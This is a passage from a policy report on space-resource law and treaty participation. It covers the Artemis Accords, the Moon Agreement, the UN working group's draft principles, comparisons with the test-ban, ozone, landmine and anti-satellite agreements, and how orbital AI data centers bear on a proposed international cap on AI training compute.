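The law lets NASA go ahead with an activity if it certifies to Congress in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of passing on technology or data with security implications, and that NASA will not knowingly involve officials directly implicated in human rights abuses. NASA has worked with China within these limits for narrow purposes. In 2021, for example, the two exchanged orbital data so that their spacecraft around Mars would not collide.

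The Wolf Amendment did not bar China from signing the Accords. It restricts bilateral activities with China by NASA and the White House science office, but does not cover the State Department. The Accords are open to any state, and regular meetings of dozens of signatories are not bilateral.

But the law removed most of the reason for China to join. NASA would have needed one certification to discuss the draft with China and another to offer China a part in the Artemis missions. By signing, China would have endorsed the American position on mining in a text it had not helped write, with little prospect of flying on the missions the text was written for. It is unknown whether China would have accepted a better offer, because the United States was in no position to make one.

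Unlike China, Russia is not subject to the Wolf Amendment, and it had worked with NASA on the International Space Station for more than twenty years. In October 2020 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said the planned Gateway station was too centered on the United States for Russia to take a large part in it. Russia therefore turned down a junior role that it could have negotiated at least until the war in Ukraine.

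### The working group in Vienna

Both sides say they support the United Nations talks, which take place in a working group of the Legal Subcommittee. China's *The Establishment of a Working Group on Potential Legal Models* (2021), dated 1 June, proposed creating such a group, and COPUOS agreed that year. The proposal came less than eight months after the first governments signed the Accords, which suggests that China was responding to them, though states had been discussing space resources in the subcommittee for several years.

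According to its official web page, UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group is to collect information, study existing law, assess whether a further framework would help, and draft "initial recommended principles". It is also to suggest next steps, which may include rules on benefit sharing. Its work plan runs from 2023 to 2027. COPUOS would have to approve the principles by consensus. The General Assembly could then adopt them in a resolution, but they would be recommendations without the force of a treaty.

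The group's chair, Steven Freeland, is from Australia, a founding signatory of the Accords and a party to the Moon Agreement. Its vice-chair, Ayman Ahmed, is from Egypt, a member of the ILRS.

Freeland and Ahmed circulated a first draft in March 2025 and a revision in July. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* separates the topics on which members broadly agreed from possible additions without such agreement. The agreed topics come largely from the Outer Space Treaty: free access, no appropriation, peaceful purposes, notice to the UN Secretary-General, and national authorization of companies. Some of the wording goes further and would require states to restore mined areas to their original condition as far as practicable and to give priority to missions for scientific research.

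Even this part was full of square brackets, which mark wording that members had not settled. Members had not decided, for example, whether states "shall" or "should" follow the principles. In April 2026 the United Kingdom's delegate argued for "should" and for a sentence confirming that the principles create no legal rights or obligations.

The other part contains ideas from both the Accords and the Moon Agreement.

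| Provision without common agreement in July 2025 | Earlier text it resembles |
|---|---|
| Extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" | Accords, Section 10 |
| States may set up temporary safety zones around mining sites | Accords, Section 11 |
| Possible later rules on equitable sharing of benefits | Moon Agreement, Article 11 |
| Possible international mechanism for "rational management" of resources | Moon Agreement, Article 11 |
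| Possible international preserves in areas of special scientific interest | Moon Agreement, Article 7 |

The first entry repeats the Accords almost word for word, but some members wanted its opening words to make it subject to the ban on appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) noted in October that the next version had still not resolved this. The three Moon Agreement ideas appear in a list of fifteen subjects that COPUOS might take up when it reviews the principles. Leaving a dispute to a future review resembles what the Moon Agreement's drafters did in 1979, although a non-binding text would not oblige anyone to negotiate.

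By April 2026 the main positions were clear. The American delegate repeated the long-standing American reading of Article II, and said it was "counterproductive" to discuss sharing benefits from resources that nobody had yet extracted on a large scale. The Chinese delegate asked for stronger provisions on benefit sharing and scientific investigation, and proposed exploring a system for registering operations. China had also sent the group a draft text on balancing the freedom to use resources with the ban on appropriation.

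Russia wanted mechanisms to monitor mining and assign liability. It also wanted a much wider definition of space resources that would include satellite orbits, radio frequencies and energy. The July 2025 draft contained bracketed wording that would exclude all three. Under the Russian definition, future rules on space resources could apply to an orbital data center, because it uses an orbit and sunlight.

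Other governments took positions between these. Germany, an Accords signatory, said that limited use of resources for missions was well grounded in the treaty, but that broader use raised important legal questions and a framework developed within COPUOS was essential. Brazil, also a signatory, has a new space law that allows for resource activities, but its delegate said that Brazil would not write detailed national rules until there was a broad international understanding. Iran wanted a binding framework eventually. The Netherlands, which belongs to both the Moon Agreement and the Accords, asked the group to take account of contributions from both.

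The group did not finish the text in April. Austria's delegate complained of "many open questions, many brackets, many options". According to the UN transcript of the closing discussion, Freeland said members had agreed to work through the draft in order, from the preamble to the principles. He and Ahmed were to send governments a consolidated version in all the official UN languages by early September 2026. The group planned up to six more meetings, beginning on 24 September, before the subcommittee's 2027 session, and still aimed for consensus by 2027.

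Consensus on a short text is possible because no major delegation opposed the exercise, but any single member can hold up a clause. The principles will therefore probably settle the meaning of Article II only if Russia accepts the American sentence or the United States accepts conditions on it.

### How later practice could settle what Article II means

Governments can settle the meaning of a treaty without amending it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice in carrying it out that establishes such an agreement.

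The Accords could contribute to such practice. Signatories might license mining companies, recognize that each other's companies own what they extract, and respect each other's safety zones for twenty years. A court or foreign ministry could then conclude that the treaty's parties understand Article II to allow ownership of extracted resources. Panama's delegate said in April 2026 that states were still establishing their practice in this field.

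Not every party would have to take part. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a party's silence may count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. This rule favors a large group with an active program, because most parties to the Outer Space Treaty will not mine anything soon and many governments might never object.

However, Russia has objected repeatedly and China has endorsed objections to the national laws, so nobody can infer their acceptance from silence. The International Court of Justice took a strict view of dissent in a 2014 case about Japanese whaling in the Antarctic. Australia and New Zealand relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission. The court held that many of these could not count as a later agreement on the whaling treaty's meaning, or as practice establishing such an agreement, because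 some parties, notably Japan, had not supported them.

By the same logic, 78 signatures cannot settle the meaning of the Outer Space Treaty over the objections of Russia and China. South Africa's delegate made a similar point in April, saying that national laws and bilateral arrangements cannot by themselves settle questions that states still dispute in multilateral talks.

The signatories' practice would still carry some legal weight. An interpreter may use the practice of some parties as a supplementary aid, although it counts for less than agreement among all of them. It could also matter commercially, because a company's title to lunar metal is worth more if courts in most industrial countries recognize it. But the value of the signatures depends on what signatories do and say afterwards. Brazil's decision to wait for international rules and Chile's doubts about safety zones show that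 some signatories regard these questions as open.

China's conduct on the Moon may eventually matter more than its speeches. Chang'e 8 is to test the use of lunar materials in preparation for the ILRS. If China extracts material, builds with it and treats it as Chinese property, that would support the narrow claim that extraction is not appropriation. It would not show that China accepts private companies selling lunar resources under national law, or that it has to respect American safety zones. Russia is a partner in the station, and if it also used the material, it would find it harder to argue that the ban on appropriation covers resources after they are extracted.

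## What other treaties show about the order in which states join

The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords are only two cases, and people draw different lessons from them. The launch states' absence from the Moon Agreement may show that powerful states must agree first, or the wording of Article 11 may have mattered more. Treaties on other subjects help to choose between these explanations because their drafters set different conditions for entry into force and the capable powers responded differently.

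### Four readings of the record

One reading is that the capable powers need to join first. Only they can break a rule about nuclear weapons in orbit or mining on the Moon, so other states' promises add little. A capable power will also hesitate to restrict itself while a rival stays free. Space law fits this reading well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed between themselves to ban nuclear weapons in orbit before the 1967 treaty, and other launch states accepted the ban later, but no launch state has joined the Moon Agreement.

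The opposite view is that a broad majority should join first. Capable powers seldom agree to restrain themselves, and if a rule needs their approval, each of them has a veto. A majority can write the rule without them, bring it into force and then penalize states that stay out, for example by refusing to trade with them. The law of the sea partly supports this view. Industrial governments negotiated the 1994 seabed agreement knowing that the convention was about to take effect without most of them, but the majority had to give up much of what it had written.

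A third reading is that the terms of a treaty matter more than the order in which states join. Most industrial states that had rejected the seabed rules accepted them once the terms changed. The United States proposed the words "common heritage" for the Moon in 1972, but came to oppose the phrase when it seemed likely to bring rules like those for the seabed.

The political scientist James Fearon gives this reading a theoretical basis in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He points out that before governments can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one of many possible versions, and they disagree about which is best. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement becomes easier because a cheat has more to lose. But they also bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. Rules for lunar mining could last for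 generations, so governments had good reason to hold out for better terms, or to postpone the bargaining as the drafters of Article 11 did.

The last reading is that neither lunar text tests whether states will restrain themselves, because restraint means giving up something a state wants and could otherwise have. Most sections of the Accords restate existing law, and most signatories have no mission to which the principles would apply. The Moon Agreement restricted mining that nobody could yet do. On this view, the Accords' 78 signatures and the Moon Agreement's seventeen parties do not show whether governments will accept limits.

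### How much a treaty demands and how many states join

The idea that we can learn little from undemanding treaties comes from a debate about why states usually comply. In the early 1990s several scholars observed that governments mostly complied with treaties even though they rarely punished violations, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments might simply be choosing treaties that were easy to comply with.

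Downs and his co-authors illustrated the point with a school board member who attends concerts to find out whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. The orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before but make no more mistakes than those in a district that kept its funding, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Judging a treaty therefore requires knowing its depth, which Downs and his co-authors define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

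Their model shows why depth makes enforcement harder. Two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Suppose that a treaty gives each state a gain of b in every period when both comply, and that a state can get an extra one-time gain of g by cheating. The other state responds by suspending the treaty for T periods, which costs the cheat b each time. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that a gain in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same gain now. The punishment therefore costs

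b × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^T).

A country has no incentive to cheat if g is smaller than what it loses from punishment, which is about 1.85b for two periods and 19b for permanent punishment. In the model, two periods are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. As the cuts get deeper, g grows faster than b, so the punishment has to last longer. Beyond a cut of 37.19 percent, even permanent suspension does not deter cheating.

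Downs and colleagues found that many arms control agreements were shallow by this measure. SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear forces, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with such an agreement does not show that either side would have accepted large cuts.

The economist Scott Barrett asked why states join treaties, since no authority can force them to and a party can usually leave after giving notice. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he argues that a treaty strong enough to deter states from staying out can also deter cheating, because the worst a cheating party can do is behave as if it had never joined.

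An invented example shows why it is hard to keep states in a treaty. Suppose that a country loses 10 by showing restraint, but its restraint gives every country a benefit of 3, including those that do nothing. If three countries act together, each gains 9 and loses 10, so they will not act. If four do, each gains 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop too and the net gain would be lost.

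A fifth country does better by staying out, where it receives 12 and gives up nothing. If it joined, it would receive 15 but give up 10, leaving 5. The treaty therefore stops at four members, even in a world of 200 countries where each would be 590 better off if all took part. Now suppose that one member's restraint brings each country a benefit of only 0.06. Restraint is then worthwhile only if at least 167 countries take part, so a treaty could attract most of the world, but even with all 200 inside each would gain only 2.

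In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) reached a similar result with a model in which countries deal with each other repeatedly. He found that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but what counts as small depends on the problem. For some problems three countries are too many, and for others 200 are few enough. Cooperation is often hardest to achieve when the possible gains are largest.

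VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes Barrett's earlier work as predicting that environmental treaties will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and argues that climate negotiations have since confirmed this. Barrett thinks a broad but shallow treaty can be better when the total cost falls as more countries take part, as it does with climate change.

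Scholars disagree about whether governments have to choose between a demanding treaty and a large membership. When Downs and colleagues asked this in 1996, they answered, "We do not know." In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they pointed out that many international organizations start small and expand, and argued that it can be rational for governments to design them that way. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off follows from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If a treaty lets members do different amounts, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others do.

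The theory supports the view that the Accords do not test whether states will accept restraint, since they require little and attract many signatures. It fits the Moon Agreement less neatly. The agreement was potentially deep for a state that expected to mine, because it ruled out owning a deposit and promised a regime for sharing the benefits, but it required almost nothing of a state without rockets. The theory predicts that states without rockets would be more willing to join, and they were. The Moon Agreement therefore shows that launch states would not accept an uncertain future burden for little present gain, but not whether they would accept a limit in return for the same limit on their rivals.

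### Four agreements outside the Moon

The table lists the capable powers that had joined each agreement and those that had not. For the test ban, the capable powers are the states with nuclear weapons. For the ozone treaty, they are the large producers and consumers of the chemicals, and for the anti-satellite pledges, the four states that have destroyed a satellite in a weapons test. Almost any army can lay landmines, so the landmine row lists only some of the larger military powers.

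| Agreement | Entry-into-force condition | Capable powers inside | Capable powers outside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by 44 named states | United Kingdom, France | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel | Not in force after 30 years, though tests have become rare |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Eleven ratifications covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | United States, European Community, Japan and Soviet Union at the start; China from 1991, India from 1992 | None | Nearly universal membership and an almost complete end to production of the main chemicals |
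| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | Any 40 ratifications | United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | In force since 1999 with about 160 parties, but no limit on the largest military powers |
| Pledges against destructive anti-satellite missile tests (since 2022) | None, because they are political commitments | United States | Russia, China, India | 37 states had pledged by the end of 2023, with no binding limit |

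### The test ban and its 44 named states

Negotiators in Geneva could not reach consensus on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, and India was the main opponent. The UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote in September 1996. Under Article XIV, as the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains, the treaty takes effect 180 days after every state listed in an annex has ratified it. The annex lists 44 states that had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Britain, Russia and China had insisted on a condition that would require India, Pakistan and Israel to ratify.

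The condition gives each of the 44 states a veto. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, but nine of the 44 are still missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

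The United States had helped to start the negotiations, and President Clinton signed the treaty on the first day. But the Senate voted 51 to 48 against it in 1999, when ratification needed a two-thirds majority in favor. Russia gave the American failure to ratify as its reason for revoking its own ratification, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This supports the powers-first reading, because Russia was unwilling to stay formally committed while its main rival was not. Russia was also at war in Ukraine and in confrontation with Washington, so it may have had other motives.

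Broad support has not changed the holdouts' minds. In a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments that support the treaty regretted the lack of further progress for many years among the named states that still had to join. This counts against the majority-first reading, at least where the majority can only express disapproval.

The treaty has still had some effect. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that oversees it, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 and fewer than 12 in the past three decades. More than 90 percent of the 337 facilities planned for the monitoring network are working, according to Kommersant. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

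The major powers stopped testing before they signed the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, shortly before signing. Their later restraint is therefore closer to a political commitment than to a legal limit, and it is fragile. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2025 President Trump said he intended to resume testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China. Both countries deny his claim that they have been testing in secret.

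The test ban treaty is not in force because its drafters ruled that the 180-day countdown could not start until all nine of the missing states had ratified. This does not show that a test ban cannot work without them. A milder condition would have made the treaty binding long ago on about 179 states, though not on the United States, Russia or China.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a better condition for entry into force than the 1996 test-ban treaty. It required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. Because it named only three indispensable states, it could enter into force in 1970 without France and China, which both joined in 1992. The 1996 treaty has a longer list of required states, including North Korea, which has not ratified it.

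### Ozone and the price of staying out

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but the ratifying states had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Small consumers could not bring it into force by themselves, however many ratified, and no single named government had a veto. It took effect in January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community as parties, representing 82 percent of CFC consumption, according to Gilligan.

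The largest users thus joined first and then put pressure on the rest. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from nonparties within a year and, under a later amendment, stop exporting to them from 1993. Barrett argues that each country would otherwise prefer to stay out and let others pay for protecting the ozone layer, but that such sanctions make it prefer to join once enough others have, so as not to lose access to their markets.

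A threat works only if the states making it would carry it out, and trade bans hurt both sides. Barrett thinks this threat was credible because the parties feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty. Banning the trade protected their own industries as well as the ozone layer. When Russia warned that it would not comply on time, the parties implied that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the implied threat worked.

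Developing countries also got ten more years to meet the limits, and from 1990 richer parties paid into a fund that covered the cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Barrett thinks these payments helped make the threat of sanctions fair to poor countries, which had done little to cause the problem. The different timetables also fit Gilligan's point that a treaty can grow without becoming weaker if its members do not all have to do the same thing.

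Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol was a deep agreement. They cited James Murdoch and Todd Sandler's conclusion that it mainly wrote down cuts polluters were already willing to make, and noted that most of the cuts came before ratification. This is a serious objection to using the early years as evidence of restraint. But the original protocol only required halving consumption of the main CFCs. By 1992 the parties had agreed to end that consumption in industrial countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. China and India had growing refrigerator industries and would probably not have stopped using CFCs on that schedule without the treaty and its funding.

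The ozone case supports the powers-first reading more strongly than the test ban does, since a core of large users made the treaty effective and outsiders followed. It also supports the majority-first reading in one respect, because a large group made it costly to stay out. The group could do this because it controlled most of the market.

The method would be difficult to copy elsewhere. In the case of CFCs, industry was developing substitutes and relatively few companies made the chemicals. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade bans strong enough to support a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate linked agreements on individual gases instead.

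### Landmines without the largest armies

The Ottawa convention, which bans antipersonnel mines, is the best case for having a majority of states join first. In 1996, consensus-based talks in Geneva produced only modest restrictions on the weapons. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately. The rules at the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, and left the talks without a deal. In December, 122 states signed the convention in Ottawa.

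The Mine Ban Treaty required forty ratifications, which could come from any states, and entered into force on 1 March 1999, fifteen months after signing began. Its parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Several of them, including Italy and Belgium, had been significant producers. The treaty is a better test of restraint than the Moon Agreement because it restrained states that could have done what it forbids.

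The convention's effect on powers that have not joined is harder to measure. The United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991, but it banned their export in 1992, five years before the convention. American policy then changed from one president to the next, and in November 2024 President Biden approved sending the mines to Ukraine. Russia has used them there on a large scale since 2022.

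Some members have left the convention because of Russia's conduct. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced their withdrawal in 2025, and the five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay. A state that fears invasion may come to think it dangerous to accept a ban that does not bind the likely invader.

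Even so, about 160 states remain in the mine ban treaty. A country that clears its minefields gets most of the benefit itself, because its farmers can use the land again whatever China or the United States does. A treaty that most states join before the major powers do can therefore do a lot of good. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has followed the same course with less success. It entered into force in 2021, after the required fifty ratifications, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. Most of its members gave up nothing they had or planned to build.

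### Anti-satellite missile tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a ground-launched missile. The test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and astronauts on the International Space Station had to shelter in their spacecraft. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind and invited other states to make the same promise.

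The pledges resemble the Accords in that one capable power went first and mainly its allies and partners followed. In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all states to make the promise, by 155 votes to 9. Of the other three states that have destroyed satellites in such tests, Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. Russia and China objected that the pledge did nothing to stop states from developing or possessing the weapons.

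They had a point that the pledge requires little. The United States had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008, and the pledge lets it keep the missiles and test them without hitting anything. Most of the other states that joined had no such weapon. The pledge also serves American interests, because the United States has more satellites than any other country and debris threatens them.

For the same reason, Russia and China have some interest in avoiding more tests whether or not they promise to. None of the four states had carried out another destructive test by mid-2025, but earlier gaps between tests had often been longer, so the recent lack of tests is weak evidence that the pledges have changed anyone's behavior.

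In 1963 both superpowers promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and they later turned the promise into a treaty. No rival has matched the 2022 pledge. This supports the view that easy promises attract states with little to give up, and suggests that one capable power cannot create a mutual limit just by going first. But the earlier agreement came after six years of failed proposals, so a rival could still match the 2022 pledge.

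### Necessary and sufficient

The claim that the capable powers must agree first may mean that a binding limit needs their agreement, or that it will succeed once they agree. The evidence that their agreement is necessary is much better than the evidence that it is sufficient.

A treaty generally binds only its parties, so the capable powers must join to be bound by it. Restraint by some states can still achieve something while others carry on. It does with landmines, because much of the benefit is local. It would have achieved much less with ozone, since factories outside the treaty could have replaced those inside. A state that gave up a mining site on the Moon might leave it to a competitor. The capable powers are therefore necessary when outsiders can cancel out the members' restraint, which is also the worry about a compute cap that leaves out a country with many chips.

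Even then, a limit may not need every capable power to join at the start. The Outer Space Treaty and the 1968 nuclear treaty both began without France and China, and the ozone treaty began without China and India. Enough of the main powers joined each treaty at the start to make the limit worthwhile for them. The test ban's drafters tried to secure every state that mattered at once, and the treaty has never taken effect.

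Agreement among the major powers on a treaty's text is not sufficient, because they can still decline to be bound by it. The United States did not block the Moon Agreement in COPUOS but never signed it. All five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the United States and China have not ratified it and Russia has revoked its ratification. The United States also signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and never ratified it. Barrett criticized the protocol's negotiators for concentrating on emission limits and giving little thought to participation or enforcement.

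Ratification by the main powers does not ensure compliance either. The main naval powers agreed to limit their warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Downs and colleagues describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Nobody could reliably detect cheating or was prepared to punish it.

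These cases don't show what effect the order of joining had on its own, because governments chose that order. The United States and the Soviet Union could name themselves in the 1967 condition because they had already agreed on the main prohibition. The Montreal negotiators could threaten to cut off trade because their countries dominated it. Canada went ahead without the largest military powers because consensus talks with them had failed. Just as Downs's orchestras may play well because they picked simple music, an agreement may start with the capable powers because its terms were easy for them to accept.

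The seabed and ozone cases show that the terms still matter once the capable powers are taking part. Rich countries joined the seabed regime after its rules changed, and poor countries joined the ozone regime after they were offered money and more time to comply. Better terms can win over a government that objected to the old ones, but even large concessions on seabed mining did not secure the two-thirds majority needed in the US Senate.

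## 2025 to 2026: data centers in orbit and the reach of a compute cap

Neither the Moon Agreement nor the Artemis Accords covers Earth orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty is the binding law. A government that wants to limit AI computing in orbit can therefore use the two texts only as precedents for how states respond to a proposed rule in space.

How much the precedents matter depends on whether anyone will put much computing in orbit, and how soon.

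### The plans

*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) lists the main American applications to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose approval a company needs to operate a satellite constellation. In January 2026 SpaceX asked to operate up to one million satellites as data centers, and wrote of adding 100 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing capacity a year. The startup Starcloud asked for up to 88,000 satellites, and the rocket company Blue Origin for 51,600. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research plan for tight clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips, with launches proposed as early as 2027.

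A company can apply for permission without having the rockets, chips or money to build what it describes. Little computing hardware is in orbit so far. In 2025, Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with a single H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has twelve working satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba. Adaspace, the Chinese company that launched them, plans a constellation of 2,800.

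### What it would cost

The attraction of orbit for data centers is electricity. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, so its solar panels produce three to five times as much energy as the same panels at a good site on Earth. It also needs no grid connection, for which American data centers can wait up to five years. These figures come from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, which tries to separate the engineering from the publicity. Its estimates are for 1 GW of computing over five years.

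| Data center | Launch cost per kilogram | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| On Earth, solar panels with gas backup | None | $36.8 billion |
| On Earth, grid power | None | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, off the grid with batteries | None | $42.5 billion |
| In orbit | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit | $50 | $30.3 billion |

Chips and related equipment account for $25.6 billion in every case, so the comparison depends on the other costs. Launch cost matters most. Forethought puts it at about $1,500 per kilogram today, and data centers in orbit would cost the same as those on Earth if it fell to around $100 per kilogram. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers can make the equipment 17 or 54 percent lighter.

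Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the computing fails each year, which leaves about 62 percent (0.91^5) after five years. It therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of launches and of all the hardware except the chips. Cooling adds much less, although critics often call it the fatal obstacle. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and Forethought estimates that lightweight radiator panels would do this for 2 to 5 percent of the total cost. Nobody has flown such panels at the necessary size.

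Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is more cautious in *Orbital Data Centers*. He calculates that an orbital data center would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies to its computers. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it could compete with data centers on Earth only if building and launching the spacecraft together cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that. He expects the first useful systems to process data from other satellites or share a communications network. An orbital data center serving users on Earth would pay off only if it exchanged little data with the ground, ran nearly all the time, lasted for years and cost very little to launch.

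The two analyses differ more in tone than in substance, since both depend on a fall in launch prices that has not happened yet. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought thinks three to five years is possible if SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, stays on schedule. It does not expect orbit to have a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but thinks much or even most new capacity in the 2030s could credibly go there.

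### Running models and training them

A compute cap limits training, the process that creates an AI model. The early orbital data centers would mostly do inference, running a finished model to answer requests. Each request is independent, so a single satellite can handle it. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, which Forethought considers orders of magnitude too slow for this.

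Google and Starcloud have proposed different solutions. Google would fly its satellites within about a kilometer of each other, where a pair of links might carry 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits per second. Starcloud wants to dock modules of about 40 megawatts (MW) to a central structure, so that cables could connect the chips. Nobody has attempted such flying or assembly at that scale, so Forethought doubts that orbital data centers will compete for the largest training runs at first.

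Slow links between satellites give governments some time, but a compute cap would still need to cover data centers in orbit. Engineers can use the same chips for training and inference, and the slow links do not limit the chips inside a single large satellite.

### Who could launch it

Forethought's slow scenario has 18 Starships in 2031, each flying once every six days. Those 1,095 launches put about 4 GW in orbit, so each gigawatt takes about 270 launches. Turyshev's separate weight estimate supports this figure. If a Starship carries 150 tonnes, 270 launches lift about 41,000 tonnes, or 41 kilograms per kilowatt. In Forethought's fast scenario, SpaceX makes more than 10,000 launches in 2028, and up to 100 GW is operating in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought says it is especially unsure of these timelines.

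At 270 launches per gigawatt, the 100 GW a year in SpaceX's application would take 27,000 launches annually, or about 74 a day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, currently allows 145 Starship launches a year.

Forethought regards Starship as the only near-term way to launch computing on a large scale. It had flown eleven times by early 2026, but SpaceX had not yet recovered and reused the upper stage, and low launch prices depend on that reuse. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, and the company has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage. China's Long March 9, designed for 150 tonnes, will probably not fly before 2030 to 2033. Europe, Japan and India have nothing comparable in development.

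For several years, the United States may be the only country capable of large-scale computing in orbit, because SpaceX is under its jurisdiction. China would probably be next. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops some of the most advanced AI models, so one company could build the models and launch and operate the chips.

### A draft treaty to cap training

The most detailed proposal for a compute cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until researchers know how to make it safe, which they accept could take decades.

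Each party would enforce these limits on its own territory and companies:

- Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 FLOP would be illegal too.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Training with less than 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.
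- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to the facility, and parties would normally refuse to sell them to states outside the agreement.

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because, as methods improve, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. A cap that seemed safe one year would be much looser two years later. For the same reason, they would ban research that reduces the compute needed to train general AI.

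An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, each with a veto, and others could join later. Only the Council could amend the agreement, and its amendments would bind every party. Parties outside the Council would have reason to object, as Reagan did to the 1982 seabed rules, that amendments could bind a state without its approval. Scher and colleagues concede that powerful states will join only if joining suits their security and economic interests.

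The draft's fifteen articles set no condition for entry into force. Its two-member Council could hardly work without both the United States and China, so in practice the agreement would need both from the start. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, and suggest a gradual path. American and Chinese leaders would first issue a joint declaration, then set up secure channels and confidential reporting on advanced systems, and later negotiate limits and inspections that other countries could join.

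### How long an illegal training run would take

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only together with the limit on FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 used for training completes about 10^15 useful operations per second. A training run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each.

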